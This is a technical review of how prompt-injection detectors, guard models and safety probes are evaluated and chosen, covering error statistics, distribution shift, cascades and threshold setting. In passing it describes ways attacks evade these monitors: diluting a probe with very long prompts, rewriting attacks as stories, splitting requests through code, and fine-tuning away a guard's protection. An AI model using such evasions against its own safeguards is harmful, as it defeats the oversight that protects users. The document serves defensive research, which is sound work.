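Suppose a classifier raises no false alarm on $n$ harmless items. If its true false positive rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a classifier raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless items, this shows only that its false alarm rate is below about 0.1%, or 1,000 per million harmless requests.

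Good classifiers will often miss even this standard. One with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms on 3,000 items, and a single false alarm raises the upper limit to about 0.16%. With 30,000 items, the same classifier would typically raise 15 false alarms, which puts the upper limit at about 0.08%. The formula also assumes the items are independent, so a test set of 3,000 paraphrases of 100 prompts may give the developer little more information than the 100 prompts would.

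These numbers apply to each kind of harmless traffic separately. Recall is also uncertain when attacks are scarce. If a classifier catches 90 of 100 attacks, the margin of error on its recall is about 6 percentage points.

Small groups also make the worst result look worse than it is. Suppose a classifier has a true recall of 80% on each of ten kinds of attack, and the test has 100 examples of each kind. The lowest of the ten measured recalls will then be about 74% on average, by chance. A developer should test the worst group again on fresh examples before trying to fix it.

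### The worst case and the average

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen prompt-injection detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA consists of emails, tables and code; AgentDojo simulates office, banking and travel tasks for an AI agent; and τ-bench simulates customer service. The table shows recall for five of the detectors, with the average and worst result calculated from Liu's figures. Liu set a separate threshold on each benchmark to give a 1% false positive rate, which is more generous to the detectors than using one threshold throughout.

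| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 50.0% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 31.7% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 51.1% | 31.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.5% | 20.1% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 30.5% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 73.3% | 37.7% |

PIGuard and Prompt Guard 2 have almost the same average, but PIGuard misses nearly everything on AgentDojo. An operator who looked only at the average would have no reason to prefer either, and one who looked only at BIPIA would choose PIGuard. The average also depends on which benchmarks the tester includes, so it makes sense to weight each benchmark by its expected share of traffic.

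A detector's rank on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its rank on another. Liu measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For recall, the three correlations were between 0.01 and 0.31, and none was statistically significant.

False positive rates were more consistent, with a τ of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks, but the rates on ordinary prose did not carry over to those benchmarks. One detector flagged 0.5% of web pages, 30.1% of the harmless text that AgentDojo's tools returned, and 66.9% of the same kind of text in τ-bench. It would have interrupted 69.1% of AgentDojo's tasks, because a task involves several such texts. An operator can easily measure this by running the agent on harmless tasks and counting how many the classifier would stop.

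Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 339 harmless texts, but by the same sample-size formula, its false-alarm rate there could still be as high as about 0.9%.

PIGuard scored 95.1% on BIPIA, but its published training set contains 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Although Liu tested it only on attack texts it hadn't seen, they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of document, so the score doesn't really measure performance on unfamiliar data. Someone who buys or downloads a classifier can't hold data out of its training, so they need to check what the developer trained it on or write new test data.

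Even within a single kind of shift, an overall score can hide opposite failures. Shire and Kim tested a small language model on four specialist subjects, where its overall F1 was 0.89. On computer code it caught only 43.5% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless texts. On legal texts it caught 99.2% of attacks but flagged 25.4% of harmless texts, though the last figure varied a lot between training runs. Combining recall and false alarms in one score can similarly hide how detectors differ. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares two detectors trained on one dataset and tested on another. The more accurate one had a lower mean false positive rate (33% against 47%) but a higher mean miss rate (26% against 17%).

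### Whether a smaller drop means a better classifier

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them new and the rest from public datasets. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, at 85.3%, but scored 33.8% on the new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy dropped by only 6.5 points. Young concludes that how well a model generalizes should be the main measure of quality, and suggests that the models with the smallest drops may be better choices where new attacks are likely.

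| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop (points) | Accuracy on all harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 65.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 88.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 91.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91.2% |

The size of the drop is a poor basis for that choice. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B lost 37.9 points, but it scored 28.6 points higher on the public prompts than the model with the smallest drop. On the new prompts it scored 2.8 points lower than that model, which is less than the 8.2-point margin of error Young gives for this subset. The two models with the smallest drops started from lower scores on the public prompts, and both got about a third of the harmless prompts wrong.

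The new prompts also favour models that flag a lot, because 135 of the 145 are harmful. A classifier that flagged everything would score about 62% on the public prompts and 93% on the new ones. Its accuracy would rise by more than 30 points, so it would rank best in the study if models were compared by how much their accuracy dropped. The new set has only 10 harmless prompts, which is too few to show which models would flag too much new harmless traffic.

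Qwen3Guard-8B's low score is still concerning because it is about 16 points below Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's on the new prompts, a gap larger than the margin of error. But Young wrote those prompts in styles expected to get past the models, so the result doesn't show how often new attacks in general would succeed. A fairer comparison would set every model to the same false positive rate and compare recall on the new attacks. Effective robustness, which compares a model's performance under shift with what its nominal accuracy predicts, avoids some of the problems with raw drops but doesn't replace that comparison.

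### Changing one thing at a time

Comparing different datasets can show that a classifier got worse, but not why. A paired test can help identify the cause by changing one feature of each item and comparing the verdicts before and after. It also needs fewer examples for the same precision. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 attacks, a change makes the classifier miss 80 it previously caught and catch 30 it previously missed. Recall falls by 5 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 points. With two separate sets of 1,000 attacks and recall near 90%, the standard error would be about 1.5 points.

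She and colleagues used this design when they added Wikipedia passages to harmful queries, which raised the average miss rate by 7.3 points. They also tested 1,569 harmless queries, where about 14% of verdicts flipped, but two thirds of those flips corrected a false alarm. The passages seem to push verdicts towards "safe", so a guard model would appear to get worse if tested only on harmful queries and to improve if tested only on harmless ones.

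The results also depended on what the guard model was judging. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on 24% of the harmful queries, the most of the five models, but it changed the fewest verdicts on harmless queries. When judging responses, it changed its verdict least often of the three Llama Guard models. Two simple remedies helped little. More reasoning reduced one model's rate of changed verdicts by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 points on responses. Telling the models to ignore the passages reduced changes in several cases, but for four of the five models, a larger share of the remaining changes on queries were from right to wrong.

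In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) tested whether guard models rely on individual words. In the training data of the guard model WildGuard, harmless prompts are often questions and harmful ones are often commands, so a harmless command can look harmful. The researchers made meaningless strings of words that are common in harmful examples. WildGuard and another guard model generally flagged more of these strings as the researchers added more words.

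They then shuffled the words of each real prompt, which destroys its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, and subtracted part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score:

$$f_{\text{adjusted}}(x)=f(x)-\alpha\lambda f(x_{\text{shuffled}})$$

Here λ depends on how many of the suspect words the prompt contains, and α sets the strength of the correction. At full strength, correcting for words associated with harm raised WildGuard's average precision over six benchmarks from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for words associated with safety raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%. Each correction worsened one of the two measures because the keywords had led to some correct verdicts as well as errors.

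Precision depends on the share of prompts that are harmful, so it is less suitable than the false positive rate for comparing results across benchmarks. WildGuard's precision was 98.4% on one benchmark and 39.9% on another, and part of that gap may come from a difference in the share of harmful prompts.

### When the labels are wrong

All of these measurements need correct labels, and developers often get them from a language model acting as a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four models under attack. On balanced samples, many of the judges were close to 50% accurate. For responses from one of the models, the area under the ROC curve for the judge JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so a different threshold wouldn't have helped much.

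Another automatic judge had already rated all of these responses harmful. They are therefore harder to classify than an unfiltered sample, which would include many plain refusals, and the four judges may do much better on ordinary data. But a developer who collects apparent successes from attack tests has filtered the data in the same way. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for the judge's false positives. Using several judges does not reliably fix this, because for some kinds of request nearly all the judges agreed and were wrong.

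Even a fairly good judge can badly distort the measured performance of a classifier. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the classifier has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The judge labels 90% of the harmful responses correctly and wrongly labels 5% of the harmless ones as harmful. It then labels 135 responses harmful, 45 of which are harmless. If the judge and the classifier make their mistakes independently, the classifier flags about 81 of the 135, so its recall appears to be 60%. Its false positive rate appears to be about 1.1%, because it correctly flags 9 harmful responses that the judge labelled harmless.

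If the judge and the classifier make the same mistakes, the classifier instead looks better than it is. For example, when both wrongly flag harmless text because it contains alarming words, the judge counts those false alarms as correct.

People therefore need to label at least a random sample from each kind of test data. Shire and Kim had two people independently check whether 200 of their harmless prompts were really harmless, and the two disagreed on one. A label error rate of 0.5% matters little when the detector flags 31% of the prompts, but it is five times a target false positive rate of 0.1%. To measure a rate that low, someone has to read every flagged item in the harmless set. If the set has 30,000 items and the rate is near 0.1%, that is only about 30 items.

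## Choosing the training data, the architecture and the model size

Kramár and colleagues used a test much like the one described above to choose a probe for Gemini. They trained about a dozen designs to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks, then evaluated them on kinds of traffic missing from the training set. Better designs eliminated some of the failures, but others persisted in every design.

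### What the Gemini study held out

| Kind of data | In training | In validation | In the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmless prompts, short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long prompts, harmless and harmful | No | No | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) | No | No | Yes |
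| Attacks rewritten as stories | No | No | Yes |

The training set had only 3,175 examples, 41 of which were multi-turn attacks. Even the familiar kinds of data changed between stages. The harmless prompts came from one Google product in training and from another in later stages. The validation set had no harmless coding prompts, but all the short harmless prompts in the final test were about coding.

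To make a long prompt, the researchers had Gemini recall public code on a related subject and added it to a short request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. Of the 2,147 long attacks, 1,711 reused requests from the training data, so the researchers left those out of the test.

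### Four ways to score a prompt

Most of the designs pass each token's activations through a small neural network and compute two numbers from the result. The value $v_j$ is high if token $j$ points to harm, and the relevance $a_j$ determines how much the token counts. The designs differ mainly in how they combine these numbers into one score:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mean:}\quad & \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\\
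\text{attention:}\quad & \frac{\sum_{j} e^{a_j}v_j}{\sum_{j} e^{a_j}}\\
\text{maximum:}\quad & \max_j\, v_j\\
\text{rolling window:}\quad & \max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{a_j}v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{a_j}}
\end{aligned}$$

(The simplest mean probe skips the neural network. The attention and maximum probes run several of these calculations side by side, called heads, and add up the results.)

An attention probe can give more weight to relevant tokens, but every harmless token keeps a little weight, and in a very long prompt these small weights add up. Suppose 20 harmful tokens have a value of +10 and a relevance of 8, and the rest have a value of −1 and a relevance of 0. Each harmful token then has about 3,000 times the weight of a harmless one. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the harmful tokens have 98% of the total weight and the score is +9.8. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they have 6%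 and the score is −0.3.

When a prompt's score is the maximum of its token scores, adding harmless tokens can't lower the score but can raise it. If one harmless token in 10 million scores above the threshold by chance, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has an 8.6% chance.

The probe averages each token with its neighbours in a rolling window of ten tokens, so a single odd token has less effect and at most nine others can dilute a harmful one.

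| Classifier | Misses, long attacks | False alarms, long prompts | Misses, short attacks | False alarms, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear) | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 1.05% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.3% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.3% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
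| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 0.3% |

The researchers set each probe's threshold on short validation data, so the long-prompt columns show the error rates an operator would have seen without any warning of the shift. The error counts are small. The selected probe's 1.2% is 10 false alarms among 812 prompts, and the miss rates are consistent with a test of about 231 long attacks, of which the selected probe missed 7 and the maximum probe missed 1. The maximum design was also erratic. A version with 20 heads instead of the usual 10 flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

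Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as changing the design, but took 22 times the resources. The activations for million-token prompts don't fit in the training chips' memory, so Kramár and colleagues had to build software to swap them in and out. A developer who trains one probe might accept this, but it is harder to accept when training each design from 100 random starting points, as they did. Picking the best of those 100 runs typically lowered the weighted test error by only 0.3 points, while the best design's error was 3.9 points lower than the mean probe's.

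The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. It tried about 2,500 probe designs. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts and 0.1% of short ones. The search had used some long prompts to rank its candidates, so this result is weaker evidence of how the probe would perform under an unforeseen shift.

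Solving the length problem did little to improve accuracy under the other shifts. The selected probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories. The attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29% and 36%, respectively. Developers need training examples of each important shift unless, as with length, they understand the failure well enough to design a classifier that avoids it.

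### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

The selected probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the story attacks, Flash did better, missing 21%, about half as many as the probe. Each can therefore correct some of the other's mistakes, and a cascade uses this without running the language model on everything. With a probe score $s$ and two thresholds, the verdict is

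$$\begin{cases}\text{harmless} & \text{if } s\le\tau_1\\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1<s<\tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a cascade that sends every prompt to the language model. They then let the probe classify the prompts with the most extreme scores, working inwards from whichever end adds less error per language model call avoided. The error can fall at first, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that the language model gets wrong.

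Switching at random between two pairs of thresholds would let an operator meet any budget exactly. But an attacker could then resend a blocked prompt until the more lenient pair was applied, so fixed thresholds are safer.

The cascade reached a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. At its most accurate setting, it sent about 8% of queries to Flash according to the main text, though an appendix gives about 3%. The 95% intervals are wide and overlap for most settings. The study is good evidence that a cascade can match the language model at a small fraction of the cost, but weaker evidence that the cascade is more accurate.

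The ranking of the probes is also only partly settled. In simulated repeats of the training and selection, the rolling-window probe beat the plain attention probe more than 99.6% of the time, but it beat AlphaEvolve's design only 51%. These repeats account for random variation in training but not in the choice of test prompts.

A cascade can't correct its first classifier's confident mistakes. If a new kind of attack scores below $\tau_1$, the language model never receives it. Developers can check for this before release by counting how many attacks of each held-out kind score between the thresholds.

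### Larger classifiers

The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly higher overall error than Flash. It raised fewer false positives but missed 16.0% of short attacks, nearly twice as many as Flash. Neither model had an adjustable threshold, so they can't be compared at the same false positive rate. The researchers also tried eight other prompts, but none reduced both misses and false positives.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic made a fairer comparison by training classifiers of five sizes on the same data. They measured recall at a fixed false positive rate and found that it rose consistently with size. For classifiers that judge the user's input, the gap in recall between familiar and held-out attacks also shrank as size increased.

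Larger classifiers also seem to make fewer mistakes on difficult harmless questions. The researchers' main classifiers, trained to block information about chemical weapons, flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level problems. At equal robustness, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer questions from both sets. The researchers conclude that the smaller classifiers lacked the knowledge to tell advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

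However, this comparison fixed robustness at only 20%, while the full system blocked 95% of held-out attacks. The benefit of size could differ at a setting an operator would use. GPQA is also much harder than ordinary traffic. Of 1,000 chemistry conversations with real users, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the protected model would have answered.

### Harmless examples and varied attacks

Sharma and colleagues generated most of their training data from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless topics. They used a language model to write requests and answers for each topic, then translated them, paraphrased them or wrapped them in known jailbreaks.

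Adding examples from the list of harmless topics prevented false alarms and also improved robustness by over 40%, even though the training data already included a large pool of ordinary harmless text. This makes sense if the operator has to keep false alarms below a limit. A classifier trained on few harmless chemistry questions gives many of them high scores, so the operator has to raise the threshold, and the classifier then misses more attacks.

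The list covered harmless chemistry, harmless requests about other subjects, and harmful requests outside chemistry, such as asking how to make a bomb, which this classifier was supposed to let through. Leaving out any one of these groups made the classifiers worse.

Adding more training data and more ways of disguising attacks also raised recall, generally including recall on held-out attacks. The quality of the data mattered as much as its variety. The team left out one set of machine-generated attacks because the examples labelled harmless were too close to the harmful topics. This kind of label noise can reverse the benefit of more data.

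The first version of Sharma and colleagues' classifier, which put resisting attacks above all else, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version for the same threats had a larger list of harmless topics, more training data, more disguises and new thresholds. It refused about 1.7% of ordinary traffic, and fewer of the attacks collected against the first version succeeded against it. The attackers had no chance to adapt to the later version, so its advantage may be smaller against new attacks.

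Classifiers did best when they started from a language model trained only to predict text. Those that started from a model already trained to be harmless did worse, probably because that model had learned a broader idea of harm. For example, it might treat any talk of explosives as dangerous when the developer wanted to block only chemical weapons.

### Why a probe and a separate classifier work well together

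Cunningham and colleagues improved this system in three steps. The first replaced separate checks of the request and the answer with one classifier that reads both. Attackers had split a harmful question into pieces scattered through computer code, or had the model use innocent names for dangerous chemicals. Such an answer looks harmless unless the classifier also reads the request. The second step added a first stage that uses little compute, and the third replaced that stage with a probe.

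| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

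Reading the whole exchange roughly halved both the weaknesses and the refusals but required 50% more computing. The last step cut computing to an eighth. Its effect on robustness is less certain than it looks in the table, because attackers found one weakness in 198,000 queries against the final system and five in 569,000 against the one before it, a difference that could easily be chance. The refusal rate rose slightly.

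A test on about 7,000 exchanges collected from earlier attacks gives better evidence for combining a probe with a separate classifier. A weighted average of their scores stopped more attacks than either alone or an average of two separate classifiers' scores. The researchers chose the weights on the same data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

The advantage comes from more independent errors. The probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. If two scores have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is $(1+\rho)/2$ times that of one score. Suppose attacks score on average two standard deviations above the threshold, so that each classifier misses 2.3% of them. Averaging the scores of two such classifiers lowers the miss rate only to 2.0% if their correlation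 is 0.9, but to 1.0% if it is 0.5.

The probe's independence likely comes from using different information. Different training labels can't explain it, since the probe was trained on scores from another fine-tuned classifier. Two separate classifiers each process the text with their own weights, and the same disguise may cause both to misclassify it. The probe uses the activations of the model under attack, which must decode the disguised request well enough to answer it. Cunningham and colleagues measured the lower correlation but didn't test this explanation.

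In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The probe isn't a full replacement for the classifier because, on its own, it stopped almost as many attacks but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

When training their probe, Cunningham and colleagues also averaged scores over a short window, in their case 16 tokens, and this reduced the number of successful attacks. They found that a probe works better with activations from every layer of the protected model. Kramár and colleagues used a single middle layer, so the Gemini probes might improve further if they used every layer.

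### Choosing between a small and a large guard

A cascade usually sends an input to the large guard model when the small one is uncertain. *SafeRoute* (2025) instead trains a small network, called a router, to predict when the small model will be wrong and the large one right. This is a better target, because calling the large model wastes compute if it makes the same mistake. The router can also catch cases where the small model is confidently wrong.

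The experiments used versions of Llama Guard with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Over six test sets, the router's average F1 at picking the right cases to send to the larger model was 0.50, compared with 0.35 for a rule based on uncertainty. The router sent about 20% of items to the larger model and came close to that model's performance.

Routers with higher F1 scores didn't always lead to better safety decisions. Routers that used an earlier layer of the small model had routing F1 scores of up to 0.57, but they sent only 11–12% of items to the large model, and the combined system's F1 fell from 0.755 to between 0.733 and 0.738. A developer should therefore compare complete systems at the same false positive rate instead of comparing routers.

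The router is itself a classifier, so distribution shift can also affect it. It handled some differences between data sets well, and it sent persuasion-based attacks to the large model far more often than it sent a well-known automated attack. But the paper warns that the router may route inputs badly when its training data lack the hard cases. Its input comes entirely from the small model, so an attack that the small model represents as harmless may never reach the large one.

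### Guard models that read the policy

A larger model or a better cascade won't help if the operator changes the definition of harm. Some guard models therefore take the policy as part of their input. *RePolicy* (2026) places DynaGuard and Granite Guardian in this group and lists WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard as models with predefined categories.

The division isn't strict. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) replaces Llama Guard 4's built-in categories with the rules of the social network Bluesky by changing its prompt. The study also uses Shieldstral, a guard model made for policies that change, but has to run it ten times per post, once for each kind of harm.

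Training a model to follow policies helps. In one of OpenAI's tests, a verdict counts as correct only if the model applies all of several policies correctly. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% right, while the model it was trained from got 32.5%. On a fixed policy, a dedicated classifier may still be better.

A guard model can reason about a policy and still not follow it. Li and colleagues observe that guard models that reason freely tend to skim the rules and rely on earlier safety training instead. Their own model has to reason in a fixed order. It first states what the user seems to want, then checks the rules that might apply, and then gives a verdict that names any broken rule.

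*Jev-Guard* (2026) handles a large collection of policies by first selecting the one that applies and then classifying the case. It selects the right policy in 93.1% of cases and classifies 93.7% of cases correctly, and the two steps together take 240 milliseconds on average. Results also depend heavily on the test. The 4-billion-parameter version of *AdaGuard* (2026) classifies 89.3% of cases correctly on one set of user-defined policies and 71.8% on another.

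These accuracies are too low to show that a model could screen all traffic at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The tests also vary the rules more than the attack style, so they give little evidence about attacks rewritten as stories. A policy-reading guard is most useful where policies change often or differ between customers, and as a second stage that handles a small share of traffic.

### When fine-tuning on harmless data removes protection

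Developers often fine-tune a guard model on text from their own field, such as medical or legal documents. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and then gave them 20 harmful prompts. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and WildGuard's from 35% to 5%.

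The test is small and its scoring is crude, because it looked for refusal keywords although guard models are built to classify requests. By this measure, Llama Guard refused only 5% of the prompts before fine-tuning and 15% afterwards, so the keywords probably missed many correct verdicts. After fine-tuning, all of Granite Guardian's outputs were unclear or off-topic, which an operator would notice quickly. Fine-tuning on Alpaca also trains a model to answer questions instead of judging them, so fine-tuning on labelled safety examples from a new field might do much less damage.

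A larger test on four sets of harmful prompts gives stronger evidence for the concern. After the same fine-tuning, the attack success rate against WildGuard rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, as judged by another guard model.

The cause resembles the feature damage that Kumar and colleagues found in image classifiers. The new examples don't train the model to preserve the difference between harmful and harmless text. Hossain and colleagues' remedy penalizes changes in the activations that separate the two. It brought Granite Guardian's refusals back to 75% and lowered the attack success rate against WildGuard to 3.6%, which is lower than before any fine-tuning. In the keyword test, it worked less well on the other two models, and WildGuard's refusals recovered only to 20%.

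General chat models have a similar weakness. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 selected harmless examples raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 chosen at random. The selected examples were often lists and math questions, so a filter for harmful words wouldn't have removed them.

However, *DataShield* (2026) finds that chat models fine-tuned on harmless data can still identify harmful prompts, although they comply with more of them than before. A probe might therefore continue to work after the chat model has become less safe. The developer would still need to retest it, because fine-tuning changes the activations the probe uses.

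The simplest precaution for a guard model is to keep labelled harmful and harmless examples in every round of fine-tuning. The developer should then repeat the full set of shifted tests, since accuracy on the new field alone won't show the loss.

### Which choices involve a trade-off

| Choice | Familiar traffic | Shifted traffic | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger classifier | Better | Better | Computing |
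| More varied attacks and harmless near-misses in training | Better | Better | Generating and checking examples |
| Probe combined with a separate classifier | Better | Probably better | A second model for some requests |
| Training on long prompts | Slightly more false alarms | Much better on long prompts | 22 times the training cost |
| Rolling window instead of plain attention | More false alarms, slightly fewer misses | Much better on long prompts | False alarms |
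| Maximum instead of plain attention | More misses | Few misses but many false alarms on long prompts | Both kinds of error |
| Policy read at run time | Often worse than a dedicated classifier | Better when the policy changes | Time and computing |
| Fine-tuning only on harmless text | May suit the new field better | Can lose much of its protection | Missed attacks |

The first three choices mostly require money and effort, so it makes sense to start with them. Cascades can also reduce the expense of a larger model by running it on only a few per cent of requests. Choosing between the scoring methods is harder, because it depends on how common long attacks will be and how many extra false alarms users will tolerate. If a developer can afford to train on long prompts, the choice can depend less on these factors, but only for shifts the developer has anticipated.

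## Setting the threshold when the shift is unknown

After a developer chooses a classifier, the operator has to decide what score triggers an action. The operator can easily calculate this threshold if they know how much harm each kind of error does and can read the scores as probabilities. In practice, the estimates of harm are guesses and the probabilities are often wrong, especially after a shift. The other methods in use replace part of this calculation with something easier to measure.

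### The cost-based rule

Suppose a request has probability $p$ of being harmful, a false alarm costs $c_F$ and a missed attack costs $c_M$. Flagging the request has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_F$, and letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,c_M$. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

$$p\ \ge\ \frac{c_F}{c_F+c_M}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general version of the threshold rule in which correct decisions can have costs too. If a missed attack is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold is a 1 in 1,001 chance of an attack, or about 0.1%. The operator should flag even a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Unequal costs therefore justify a safety margin even if traffic never changes.

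The probability $p$ depends on the prevalence π. Bayes' theorem separates the two and turns the rule into a condition on the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\ \ge\ \frac{c_F}{c_M}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

With the same costs and 1 harmful request in 10,000, the right-hand side is about 10. If harmful requests become ten times as common, the right-hand side drops to about 1. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, a well-calibrated score $s$ corresponds to a likelihood ratio of $s/(1-s)$, so the threshold on the score drops from 0.91 to 0.5.

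Some developers change the mix of training examples instead of the threshold. Elkan works out how many harmless examples to add or remove for any desired threshold, but argues that changing the mix barely affects what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and accounting afterwards for how bad each kind of error is.

Fallback makes false alarms cheaper, which justifies a lower threshold. But the less capable model may still give an attacker some help. If $c_H$ is the harm that remains after the system flags an attack, the threshold becomes

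$$\frac{c_F}{c_F+c_M-c_H}$$

Suppose a wrongful refusal has a loss of 1, a wrongful fallback 0.2 and a missed attack 1,000. If the weaker model is useless to attackers, using it instead of refusing lowers the threshold from 0.10% to 0.02%. If it gives attackers 30% of the help they wanted, the threshold is about 0.03%. The best fallback model is therefore much less useful than the main model for attacks but nearly as useful for everything else.

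### Capping one kind of error

An operator who can't put a cost on a missed attack may still know how many false alarms users will tolerate. The Neyman–Pearson approach, named after two founders of hypothesis testing, sets a cap α on one error rate and minimizes the other:

$$\min\ \text{miss rate}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{FPR}\le\alpha$$

The operator could cap the miss rate instead, but would then need a representative sample of future attacks, which is much harder to collect than harmless traffic.

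The obvious method, choosing the lowest threshold that flags no more than a fraction α of a sample of harmless requests, can leave the true error rate above α. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) tested this method on 1,000 simulated data sets with a cap of 5%. Because the sample rate is as likely to be too low as too high, only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below the cap, and cross-validation did no better.

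Their remedy is to choose a slightly higher threshold. If the operator sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest of $n$ harmless scores, the probability that the true false positive rate exceeds α is at most

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom nj(1-\alpha)^j\alpha^{\,n-j}$$

The operator picks the smallest $k$ that keeps this below a chosen tolerance, such as 5%. With a cap of 0.1% and 30,000 harmless requests, the obvious method allows 30 flags, but the corrected method allows only 20. With fewer than about 3,000 requests, no threshold taken from the sample can give the guarantee.

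*Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review, points out that the cost-based rule gives no such control over the error rate. But a cap doesn't account for prevalence or the harm from a missed attack. For example, an operator with a cap of 0.1% would keep the same cap even if attacks became a hundred times as common.

The guarantee also holds only for traffic that resembles the sample. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) notes that a classifier that met the cap on old data may exceed it when the harmless data change. The paper's method combines a large old sample with a small labelled one from the new setting. If the old sample turns out to be irrelevant, the method does about as well as using the new sample alone.

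In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied them to real users' harmless prompts from ToxicChat. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with stored examples, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model, which is more than sampling error in the 200 Dolly prompts can explain.

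Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate closer to the target. At those thresholds, the detectors missed many attacks of some kinds, in some cases despite a large area under the ROC curve. An operator should therefore set the threshold to meet the false positive target on harmless traffic from the product.

### Keeping several classifiers in reserve

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, deal with the case where both costs and prevalence are unknown. The expected cost per request at a point on the ROC curve is

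$$\pi\,(1-\text{recall})\,c_M+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}\,c_F$$

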